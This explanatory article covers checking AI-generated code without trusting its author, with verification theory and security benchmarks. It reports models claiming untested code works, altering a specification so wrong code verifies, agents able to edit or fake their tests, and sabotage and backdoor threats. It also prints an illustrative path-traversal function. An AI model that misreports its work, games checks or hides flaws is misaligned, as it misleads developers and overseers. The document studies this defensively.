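# Checking AI-generated code, rules and models without trusting the model that wrote them

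## What it means to check an artifact without trusting its author

An *artifact* is something a language model generates that people then use separately from the model, often long after the session that produced it has ended. It may be a computer program, a set of decision rules, a predictive model, or a scorecard (a table that turns facts about a loan applicant into points). The *generator* is the AI model or agent that produced the artifact. A *checker*, which can be a program, a procedure or a person, has to accept or reject the artifact before anyone relies on it.

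Generated code usually comes with comments, a design summary and an assurance that it works. Checking the code without trusting its author means giving none of this any weight as evidence, though it may suggest where to look. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a talk on how to establish that generated code is correct, Vojdani (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to build and validate a tool. The model wrote in the README that the tool worked, but a simple demonstration produced the wrong output. When challenged, the model replied that it had never run the demonstration. This need not imply bad intent, since a model can generate a false assurance as easily as a true one, and the two look alike on the page.

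The problem is pressing because models now write so much code. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. That figure calls for some caution because Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) also points out that the prospectus never defines a "contribution" and that no third party has verified the internal metrics. There is no figure for the whole industry because the published percentages count different things, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains. The people who might catch errors are also reading less of the code. de Moura (2026), in *When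 AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that he always accepts the proposed changes and no longer reads them, though Karpathy is more cautious with code he cares about.

### A function that unpacks archives

The Python function below, constructed for illustration, takes a zip archive and writes its files into a folder.

```python
# Constructed for illustration. Do not use.
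import os, zipfile

def unpack(archive, folder):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive) as z:
        for name in z.namelist():
            if name.endswith("/"):       # a folder entry, nothing to write
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(z.read(name))
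```

Given an archive that holds `report.txt` and `images/logo.png`, with `inbox` as the folder, the function correctly creates `inbox/report.txt` and `inbox/images/logo.png`. But the line that builds `target` joins the folder to a file name that the archive's creator chose. If that name is `../settings.txt`, the target becomes `inbox/../settings.txt`. Two dots mean "one folder up", so the function writes the file next to `inbox` and overwrites any `settings.txt` already there. If the name starts with a slash, Python's `os.path.join` drops the folder and uses the name as the complete address. Anyone who can send the program an archive can therefore replace any file that the program has permission to write. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal.

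Judging the function wrong requires a *specification*, a statement in words or formal logic of what it should have done. A specification for `unpack` might require that every file in the archive ends up in the folder with its contents unchanged, and that nothing outside the folder changes. The function violates the second requirement. A single test needs only the right answer for one input, and the source of that answer is called the *oracle*. The oracle is easy to get here, because a tester who packs the archive still has the original files to compare with the output. For a scorecard that predicts whether a borrower will default, the tester may have to wait two years for the outcome that serves as the oracle.

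A *functional test* checks whether the artifact does its job on ordinary input, and a *security test* checks whether it withstands hostile input. `unpack` passes the functional tests that most people would think of, including nested folders, large files and empty files. It fails the first security test with a name containing `..`. According to de Moura, nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests, so it is common for code to pass functional tests but fail security tests.

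Even a fair test can mislead if something it depends on is broken. The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be correct for its verdict to be reliable. When a tester compares unpacked files with originals, the trusted base includes the comparison script, the originals, the Python interpreter and the operating system. It excludes the generator, which is the purpose of checking this way. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the check depends on it, so a bug in it could make a wrong answer pass.

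It takes some care to work out which tools must be trusted. SampCert, a library for privacy-preserving statistics, comes with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (a system for writing proofs that a machine can check). Its developers built their own extractor to turn the proved code into the program that users run, bypassing Lean's compiler. The deployed library is therefore exposed to bugs in the extractor but not to bugs in the compiler.

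### Why checking can cost less than making

Checking a piece of work without trusting its author often takes far less effort than redoing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051 takes 23 divisions if you try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until you reach 83, which divides 8051 exactly, giving 97. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. The difference grows with larger numbers. For suitably chosen numbers of several hundred digits, no publicly known method can find the factors on today's computers in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check a proposed pair almost instantly.

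The checker in this example multiplies the two factors and compares the product with 8051. The result is the same whether the factors came from a careful mathematician, a lucky guesser or a liar, and a wrong pair always fails. The specification must also require both factors to be greater than 1. Otherwise the checker would accept 1 and 8051, which is a useless answer.

Computer scientists use this asymmetry in *certifying algorithms*, which return an answer together with a witness, or evidence that the answer is right. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), the program receives an input *x* and returns an output *y* and a witness *w*. A separate checker reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*. *GraphTrials* (2024), a paper on visual proofs, gives three conditions for a witness test, following McConnell and colleagues,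 who popularised the idea. Acceptance must guarantee that the answer is correct, the test must be quick to run, and the argument that acceptance implies correctness must be simple. The last condition matters most for trust, because a person has to be able to see why the checker is right.

Checking a result can take far less computation than producing it. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any list of a given length in order, and proving that no shorter sequence would work requires an enormous search. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a checker for one such proof. The original search left a 27-gigabyte log of about 70 million intermediate findings. The checker verified each finding instead of trusting it, but skipped the search that had led to it, which made it several orders of magnitude faster. The checker could itself be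 faulty, and a second checker would have the same problem, so the researchers extracted the checker's code from a machine-checked proof of the underlying theory. This reduced what had to be trusted to the proof assistant, the extraction step and whatever ran the extracted code.

Some answers are much harder to support with checkable evidence than others. A list of matching names is enough to show that two networks are identical apart from the names of their nodes. Showing that no such list exists takes a proof, and *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) reports that this proof is usually much larger than the network. Even so, the paper's proof checker is far simpler to implement than the algorithm whose result it checks.

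Programs are even harder to check, because a claim about a program concerns every input it could receive. `unpack` comes with no short piece of evidence like "83 and 97". Vojdani lists what the available techniques provide instead. Testing yields concrete counterexamples but cannot show that no bugs remain. Sound static analysis, which reasons about all possible runs of a program without running it, can provide a witness of correctness but raises false alarms. Formal verification produces a proof that a machine can check, but describing the system precisely takes a lot of work. Language models acting as reviewers supply counterexamples and explanations, some of them invented. A model's counterexample is still useful because anyone can run it and see whether the program fails.

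### Three assumptions about the generator

The confidence a passed check justifies depends on how any flaws got into the artifact, and three assumptions about this cover the cases that matter. Each assumption describes how a generator relates to a check, so the same model can fall under different assumptions in different settings.

The mildest assumption is that the generator *makes mistakes*. Its flaws come from gaps in its training or its understanding of the task, and where they fall doesn't depend on how anyone will look for them. `unpack` fits this assumption because many ordinary programs join a folder to a file name, and ordinary archives never expose the problem. Tests catch mistakes to the extent that the test inputs resemble the inputs that trigger them. Mistakes need not be random, and a model that omits the safety line once may well omit it every time.

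A generator that optimises against a check produces whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it does the job. This happens through selection alone, without any motive. Training that rewards a model for passing tests creates this situation, and so does an agent that revises its code until the tests pass. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of flawed programs. If an agent keeps submitting flawed variants, each with the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one has passed by the fiftieth attempt is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even though the checker is no worse than it was at the start.

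The worst-case assumption is that the generator *deliberately conceals flaws*. It may do so because an outsider has tampered with it. De Moura describes an adversary who plants subtle weaknesses in everything a model writes by poisoning its training data or compromising the service through which people reach it. The tendency may also come from the model itself. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic's own research has observed code sabotage by advanced AI systems in controlled tests. The first risk factor in the company's prospectus, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, warns of models that have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Neither the tests nor the risk factor shows how often this happens in ordinary programming, since controlled tests can establish that a behaviour is possible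 and companies word risk factors broadly to protect themselves.

`unpack` could have a hidden flaw that makes it handle paths unsafely only when the archive contains a file with one particular twenty-letter name. Random testing would almost certainly miss that name, but someone reading the code might wonder why it was there. A more capable author would choose a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. For example, the function could check the file name for two dots before decoding special characters, so an encoded pair of dots would get through. A reviewer who found this would assume it was an accident, and might be right.

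### How a check loses its independence

A check protects against a generator only while the generator has no hold over it. It can lose that independence in three ways.

One is for the generator, or a close relative such as another version of the same model, to *write the tests or the specification*. A model that did not think of hostile file names while writing `unpack` is unlikely to think of them while writing its tests, and the tests will pass. A model can also change a formal specification so that a wrong program verifies. Vojdani retells a case from a system that researchers at Amazon and MIT built to turn plain-language requests into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A user wanted a number sequence in which each value is the sum of the three before it, starting 0, 0, 1, but mistyped the rule, so that it added the values one, two and four places back. The value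 at position 3 then depended on position −1, which does not exist, and the verifier rejected the program. The model added a new starting value, a 1 at position 3, and everything verified. The altered sequence agrees with the intended one up to position 4, but at position 5 it gives 3 where the user wanted 4. The verifier's result was correct for the specification as the model had changed it, and the error was found only because the system also translated the Dafny code back into plain language.

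A related model can still be a useful checker. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic went back over earlier incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the underlying bugs before release. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so that is a real gain, although Claude's review would still have missed the other two thirds.

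A check also loses its independence when the generator can see it and fits the artifact to it. If the tests for `unpack` include an archive with a file called `../evil.txt`, the easiest way to pass is to refuse that exact name. De Moura warns of the same weakness with a determined attacker, who can read the tests and plant bugs that they will miss. How much harm this does depends on both the generator and the check. A generator that merely makes mistakes usually gains from seeing the tests, as programmers do, because they clarify the task. Some checks also lose nothing by being public. For example, a factorization such as 83 × 97 can be checked by multiplying, and knowing this doesn't help anyone get wrong factors accepted. A test suite covers only a few inputs, so a generator with access to it can produce code that fails on other inputs without being caught. A proof that covers every input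 leaves no such gap, provided that the specification says what its users meant and was not written by the generator.

Finally, the generator can *control the environment in which the check runs*. Coding agents often work in a folder that also holds the tests, the expected answers and the script that runs them. An agent with permission to edit those files can delete a failing test, change the expected answer or replace the script with one that prints a success message. On code-hosting services such as GitHub, the instructions for which tests to run are normally stored in the same repository as the code, so one change can alter both the program and which tests are run on it.

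This can happen with `unpack` without any scheming. Suppose a tester, suspecting path traversal, runs the function on an archive that contains the file `../expected/report.txt`, and keeps the correct answers in a folder called `expected`, next to `inbox`. The function overwrites the correct answer with the file from the archive, the script compares the two copies, and they match. For a reliable result, the tester has to run the function on an isolated machine, keep the answers where the function cannot reach them, and compare the files outside that machine.

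## Security flaws and subtle errors in generated code that works

`unpack` is an invented example, but researchers have been counting flaws like it since the first coding assistants appeared. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, recall a study from 2021 that found about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs vulnerable. They also cite a user study by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. (This is a different de Moura from the one quoted earlier.)

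Depending on the study, between a quarter and four fifths of a current model's programs contain the flaw the researchers were looking for. Most of this variation comes from which tasks the studies chose and how they detected flaws.

### Three ways to find a flaw

Most studies classify flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a catalogue in which MITRE gives each type of mistake a number (path traversal is CWE-22). Researchers pick some of these weaknesses, set tasks in which a programmer could easily introduce them, and check each program for the weakness its task was designed to test, so a program that passes may still have other flaws.

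The easiest check is a static scanner, a tool that looks for known insecure patterns in code without running it. One such pattern is pasting the user's input into the text of a database query, which lets an attacker type in their own database commands, an attack called SQL injection. A scanner can process thousands of programs with little effort, but it misses any flaw for which nobody has written a rule. Santos de Moura and colleagues give an example from SecurityEval, an early set of security-related programming tasks. When its developers checked Copilot's code, the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Scanners also flag some code that no attacker could exploit.

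Manual review catches far more, but it is too slow for large amounts of code. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied 380,800 programs, and a reviewer spending one minute on each would need more than three working years.

The remaining option, dynamic testing, is to run the program and attack it, as with the archive that breaks `unpack`. If a file outside the folder changes, the flaw is real and exploitable. If the attacks fail, the test shows only that the program withstands the attacks in the test suite. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, points out that the most valuable bugs appear only after long chains of unusual conditions, so a search that finds nothing has often failed to reach them.

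Some security tests that appear to check a running program only scan its source code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) started from an existing collection of reproducible vulnerabilities and found that many of its security tests searched the source code for a keyword or an error message. One suite accepted a vulnerable program after a single comment line was added. A generator that merely makes mistakes is unlikely to write that comment by chance, but one that optimises against the check could easily end up writing it. Attacking the running program is a more reliable test of such a generator, as long as it can't see which attacks are coming. Neither method offers much protection against a generator that deliberately conceals flaws, because both look for known weaknesses where a tester expects them.

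Whatever the method, security results mean little unless the programs are also tested for whether they work, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. The more careful studies therefore report how many programs both work and withstand attack.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, published in October 2026, from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records, and five security engineers reconstructed the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java programs. The team removed the code that had contained each flaw and asked an agent to write it again at three sizes, for a total of 450 tasks. The agent fills in one or more functions in the smallest size (a median of 94 lines in the original code), rewrites whole files in the middle size (480 lines), and rebuilds much or all of the project's source code in the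 largest (2,480 lines).

The specifications describe what the code must do and never mention security. One task asks for a service that attaches storage drives by running the operating system's `mount` command. The specification gives the form of the command but not how the program should launch it, and some ways of launching it can let an attacker run a second command. The agents could build and run their code, but they had no network access, and the researchers had removed the project's version history, cached copies and anything else that might reveal the original code. Hidden functional and security tests graded a single attempt at each task.

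The researchers also tested the tests, using four controls:

- The repaired original had to pass both suites, which shows that the task is solvable.
- The vulnerable original had to pass the functional suite and fail the security suite.
- The project with the code still missing had to fail both. In eight of 762 trial tasks it didn't, mostly because a service that could not start was immune to attack, and the researchers dropped the vulnerabilities concerned.
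- The vulnerable original with the repair pasted in as comments had to fail the security suite, which rules out tests that only read the text.

Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which is a conflict of interest because Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max drafted the tests and specifications and was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle, and the five engineers reviewed every specification against the tests and the repair. If Qwen overlooked some attacks, vulnerable programs would have passed as secure, and the published security rates would be too high.

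The six agents were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. They passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, with 25.1% of its programs passing both the functional and security tests. Of its 450 programs, 410 worked, but 297 of those were vulnerable to at least one attack. Kimi K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest combined score, 16.4%. About four in five of its working programs had a known type of vulnerability.

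These rates don't carry over to ordinary programming. Every task is set at a point in the code where human programmers had already made a mistake, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities that needed long fixes in large projects. They also had no human programmers attempt the same tasks, so the results can't show whether people would do better. Livshits summarises one direct comparison, by Chong and colleagues, in which a static scanner found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's solutions to programming puzzles than in human ones. This difference is much smaller than the benchmark's headline results might suggest, but the comparison used an older model and short puzzles.

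### Which flaws the agents avoid

The results differ sharply by type of weakness. The table pools all six agents and all three task sizes.

| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Programs that work | Programs that work and resist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
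| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory outside the area it should use. The defence is usually a short check next to the code that needs it. In one task, from the image-file library libheif, the code follows a chain of references from one image to another. Five agents wrote a loop that stops when the list of references is empty. GPT-5.6 Sol left out that check, and every malformed test image crashed its version. Careful programmers include such a check out of habit, even when they aren't thinking about attackers.

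Whether a program has an injection flaw depends on how it passes on its input. In the `mount` task, four agents gave the operating system the command and its arguments as a list, so an attacker's text could only be an argument. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 built a single string and sent it to a shell, which runs any text after a semicolon as a new command. Both approaches passed the same functional tests.

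Deserialization turns stored text back into objects in a running program. One deserialization task was to write a service that imports configuration files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3 used the library's default loader, which creates any kind of object the file specifies, including objects that write to the disk. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but it tried only harmless files, and all four attacks on its service succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed.

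The weaknesses at the bottom of the table are those whose defence depends on an unwritten rule. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something on their behalf. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, lets users supply the address of a model to install, and an address that begins with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. All six agents wrote code that would read any file, including the one that lists the machine's user accounts. The original fix was a single check that the file is inside the models folder. Across the seven vulnerabilities of this type, 3 of 126 attempts worked and resisted attack. For information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, 1 of 144 did.

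Wu and colleagues conclude that agents write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, without thinking about how someone might attack it once it is in use. In some cases of information exposure, the tests are arguably unfair because they penalize agents for breaking a rule they were never given, and only a program's owner knows which data is confidential. This objection is weaker for LocalAI, because few owners would want strangers to read arbitrary files from their server, and an agent in doubt could have restricted access by default.

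Every agent produced a smaller share of working programs on larger tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro falling from 84.0% to 61.3%. Task size had much less effect on security. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0% in Wu and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the score as flat or rising for every model. They suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the structure of the vulnerable original, whereas an agent building a module from scratch chooses its own checks. The auditors also saw agents reproduce the original project's code from memory, including the flaw.

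Success at one size did not reliably predict success at the others. Claude Fable 5 avoided the flaw at one or more sizes for 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but at all three sizes for only 18. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent produced a program that was both working and secure.

### Asking for secure code

Four of the agents repeated all the tasks with one extra sentence asking them to avoid vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and those of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 rose by more than 15 points, while their functional scores hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one point. Wu and colleagues infer from the remaining failures that the models lack knowledge of secure programming. But the gains suggest that the models already knew how to avoid many of the flaws, since a reminder was enough to prevent them. The reminder did little to prevent request forgery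 and information exposure, where the agent would have had to work out an unstated rule.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that hints helped less. Their benchmark, SusVibes, first appeared in December 2025 and contains 186 feature requests for existing Python projects, each for a feature that a human programmer had once implemented insecurely. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. The agents already had a general reminder about security. Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of working, secure solutions only to 15.1%. Asking it to identify the risks itself raised that share to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50.0%. The models tested are about a year older than those in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, which may explain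 part of the difference.

One SusVibes task shows how hard a flaw can be to notice. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check so that the answer always takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. Its answers were all correct, but an attacker could time them to find out which usernames exist.

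### Whether newer models are safer

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues published a study of 32 models from seven families, covering three successive versions of each family. Two of the families, from Google and OpenAI, are proprietary, and five are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the models. The study used CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that cover 31 weaknesses. In each task, the model receives the first line of a function and a comment saying what the function should do, and writes the rest. CWEval then runs a functional test and a security test on each program. With 100 attempts per task, the 32 models produced the 380,800 programs mentioned above.

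Their main measure is the *functionality-security gap*, the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure. For OpenAI's leading models, the gap fell from 0.30 with GPT-4o to 0.13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven model families produced more secure working code in their newest version than in their first, but none closed the gap. In the newest versions, it ranges from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

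The gap between the share of programs that work and the share that also resist attack can stay nearly the same even as models improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced working programs 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time, yet the gap shrank by less than three points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The same figures imply that the share of programs that both work and resist attack rose from about 38% to 66%, and that the share of working programs with a vulnerability fell from about 45% to 30%. The drop in vulnerable working programs matters most to a developer who keeps only code that works.

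The researchers also estimated what happens when a model gets 50 attempts. The gap shrinks in every family, because more attempts make it more likely that at least one program is secure. This helps only if the developer can identify the secure program, which can't be done with the functional tests.

An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks and found that GPT and Claude narrowed the gap while Meta's open-weight Llama did not. The newer study tested five open-weight families instead of one, and all five had narrowed their gaps significantly by the newest version, with either one attempt or 50. Smaller, cheaper models are a bigger concern. In 13 of 22 comparisons they did not differ significantly from the leading model of the same family and generation, but in eight of the other nine they were less secure.

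Progress varied by weakness, and some newer models did worse than older ones. In one task, the program searches a text for a pattern that the user supplies. Older models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. Their newest models treated the pattern as a *regular expression*, a small language for describing text. This allows more flexible searches, but it also lets an attacker write an expression that keeps the program busy for a very long time. OpenAI's newest models also wrote code that read past the end of memory areas in tasks where GPT-4o's code never did.

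Two weaknesses barely improved anywhere. In *log injection*, the program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. In *HTTP response splitting*, an attacker uses line breaks to add lines to a web server's reply. The defence against both is to remove the line breaks. GPT-5 did so in more than half of its working programs that were tested for response splitting, so the models are capable of it.

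The programming language affects how often working code is insecure, because models tend to take the easiest route the language offers. In tasks that check digital signatures, 73% of working Go programs accepted signatures they shouldn't have, against 4% of Python programs. Python's library won't run until the programmer names the permitted algorithm. In the YAML tasks, the Python version supplies an unsafe loader, and 80% of working programs were vulnerable. JavaScript's loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs were vulnerable. In the tasks that unpack archives, the C and C++ programs copied an example from the prompt that has no path check, while most Go programs added one.

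CWEval is older than most of the models, so some may have seen its tasks in training, which would exaggerate the improvement. The results for several weaknesses also come from only one or two tasks each. Neither problem easily explains why log injection remains so common.

### Why Veracode's numbers look better

Veracode (2026), a company that sells code-scanning tools, published much higher security rates in October 2026. The 18 models it tested chose the secure implementation in 62% of tasks on average, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for the highest rate, 73%. The company also claims that a cheaper model plus its scanner is more accurate than an expensive model alone, but gives no measurement to support this.

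Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes the method, which uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, log injection, weak encryption, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. In each task, the model fills in part of a single function, and Veracode's own scanner examines the result. That first study covered more than 100 models, and 45% of the tasks ended in a flaw, close to de Moura's figure.

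GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% in Veracode's test but 24.7% in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, or 27.7% if only its working programs count. Much of the difference comes from what Veracode leaves out. The company chose weaknesses for which a single function can be written either safely or unsafely. It excluded path manipulation, the kind of flaw found in `unpack`, because the model would need to know which paths are legitimate in the application. Agents in the larger benchmark almost never avoided flaws that depend on such knowledge.

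Program size matters too. In each Veracode task, the model makes one decision in one short function. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the same decision may be part of a program hundreds of lines long, and the program must withstand every attack in a suite that averages nearly seven tests. Models avoided SQL injection in 84% of Veracode's tasks, but only about 24% of the benchmark's working programs avoided it. Short tasks aren't always easier, though. Models avoided cross-site scripting in 18% of Veracode's tasks, compared with about 35% of the benchmark's working programs. The benchmark has only six vulnerabilities of that type, however.

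The tasks probably explain more of the difference than the scanner does. Veracode says it chose weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately, and its results can agree closely with the attack-based ones where the two overlap. For example, its pass rate for log injection is 13%, in line with the near-universal failure that Santos de Moura and colleagues found by running the programs. Veracode doesn't test whether the code works, but a manual check of a small sample found that it was extremely rare for a program to be secure only because it didn't work.

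In the October release, the pass rates for the four weaknesses average about 50%, well below 62%, so they probably include older models, though the release doesn't state this. The release also gives the previous record as 68%, but Veracode's October 2025 update lists GPT-5 mini at 72%. Against that score, the best result rose one point in a year.

Models do much better on short tasks when they get help. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built a system that looks up relevant weaknesses, writes its own tests and lets the model repair its code. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced programs that worked and resisted attack in 92.1% of attempts on CWEval. This result is for functions of about ten lines, and nobody has yet shown anything similar for whole projects.

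### Code that refers to things that don't exist

A model can also invent a function, package or version number that fits a programming language's naming habits but doesn't exist. In the configuration task described above, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called a Java method named `nextEntry()`, but the real method is `getNextEntry()`. The agent had tried to build the program, but the build failed because the isolated machine had no network access. It attributed the failure to the missing network, reread its own file and reported that the code was verified. Like the README in Vojdani's example, its report described a check that never took place. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 had the same network problem, but they found copies of the required libraries on the machine and compiled their code offline.

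An invented package can be more dangerous than an invented method, which a compiler catches. Python and JavaScript programmers usually install packages by name from public registries, where anyone can claim an unused name. If a model makes up a name that nobody has claimed, the installation fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can ask a popular model for code, see which package names it invents, and register them with malicious contents. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's package without any error message. If the package also works as expected, the functional tests pass.

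The Last Secure Code Benchmark can't detect this danger because it runs code on sealed machines, where an invented package would just stop the program from building. On a developer's own computer, it is safer to compare each dependency and its exact version against a list compiled independently of the generator. Confirming that the package exists isn't enough, because the attacker's package would also pass that check.

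### Wrong answers at the edges

Code that passes a functional test suite can still mishandle unusual input. Each task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark has about 11 functional tests, and Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes such tests "functionally plausible" rather than correct.

`unpack` contains a mistake of this kind that is unrelated to hostile file names. A zip archive can hold two files with the same name. The function reads each file in the list by name, but Python's zip library returns the last file with that name both times. The earlier file's contents are lost without a warning, which violates the requirement that every file arrive unchanged. A tester who compares the extracted files with those in an ordinary archive would not find the mistake.

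Kimi K3 found a similar problem in its own configuration importer, which reported success with zero files imported when given a corrupt archive. Kimi fixed this because the specification described what should happen with a damaged archive. Otherwise, it would have had no clear reason to treat the result as wrong. Speed can also be a problem, and Qwen3.8-Max's failures often came from programs that got stuck waiting for themselves or became extremely slow on certain inputs.

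Some errors are easy to catch when the correct output is known. Livshits reports that GPT-4o wrote a version of SHA-1, a standard algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of a file, that compiled but gave wrong values. The correct fingerprints of many sample texts are public, so one comparison exposes the error, but most programs have no such published answers.

Repairs can introduce new errors. Al Mamun and Uddin asked a small Qwen model for a function that stores values in the header of a web reply, and all five of its attempts let an attacker add extra lines. They then gave the model a description of relevant weaknesses, and it added a check that blocked the attack. The check also rejected `en-US, en;q=0.9`, an ordinary way for a browser to list its preferred languages, so four out of five attempts failed the functional tests. Anyone who asks a model to fix a vulnerability therefore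 has to repeat the functional tests as well as the attack.

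## How a generator's errors and biases pass into what it makes

Some flaws in generated code have little to do with the task. An agent may copy them from code already in the project, or turn a prejudice from its training into a decision rule. Unrelated words in a prompt can change how secure the code is, and a model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that nobody would find by reading that output. The source of a flaw determines which checks can reveal it, and ordinary functional tests reveal almost none of these flaws.

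### Flaws copied from the surrounding code

A coding agent that adds a feature to an existing project usually reads the neighbouring files first. If the project already has a function that unpacks archives without checking for `..` in file names, an agent writing a second unpacking function may repeat the flaw. Wu and colleagues suspected that their agents did something similar, but their benchmark could not separate the influence of existing code from other causes.

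Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, isolated the influence of existing code by setting identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure that code was. In 96 of the tasks, the agent wrote a web application in a project that held up to five other applications, none of which the new one needed. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, and also ran the tasks with no other applications in the project. The other 20 tasks came from real C and C++ projects with known memory-safety flaws. The researchers removed the code at the site of the flaw and asked the agent to write a replacement, while similar code elsewhere in the project either had or lacked the necessary safety check. They confirmed that changing the similar code neither created nor removed the flaw at the original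 site.

The study asked five questions. The differences below are in percentage points, averaged across agents.

| Question | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents copy vulnerabilities? | 3.4 fewer secure programs with insecure neighbours than with none | 35.4 fewer than with secure code nearby |
| Do agents copy secure patterns? | 4.4 more secure programs with secure neighbours than with none | Same 35.4-point gap, since these tasks have no neutral version |
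| Do instructions change this? | "Follow the existing style" strengthens both effects, and a warning about bugs weakens them | Gap of 39 to 55 when told to follow the style, 11 to 32 with a warning or a security reminder |
| Do flaws of an unrelated type matter? | Small changes in no consistent direction | Not tested |
| Do agents recognise the flaws they copied? | Not tested | Yes in 69.9% of reviews, if someone asks |

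The gap between secure and insecure neighbours was 7.8 for the web projects, compared with 35.4 for the C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the agents' need to read the surrounding code to finish the C and C++ tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, avoiding the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't.

These 20 tasks are not typical, because the researchers chose places where the project contained something similar to copy. They also counted a C or C++ program as working if the project compiled, so some programs counted as successes may do the wrong thing. Both versions of each task were judged this leniently, so the gap between them is more reliable than the success rates.

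Warning the agents against copying bugs made them rely less on existing code, whether or not it was flawed. In the web tasks, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, compared with an instruction to follow that code's style. A general security reminder worked better for some agents. With that reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it was insecure.

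A reviewer who checks that new code matches the rest of the project would approve a copied flaw, because it does match. Attacking the running program reveals the flaw wherever it came from. Once a tester finds one, the next step is to search the project for the same pattern, including in code that agents have added since, because any remaining copies will serve as examples for the next agent. Sun and colleagues expect such copying to make projects less secure over time, though they measured only a single round of additions.

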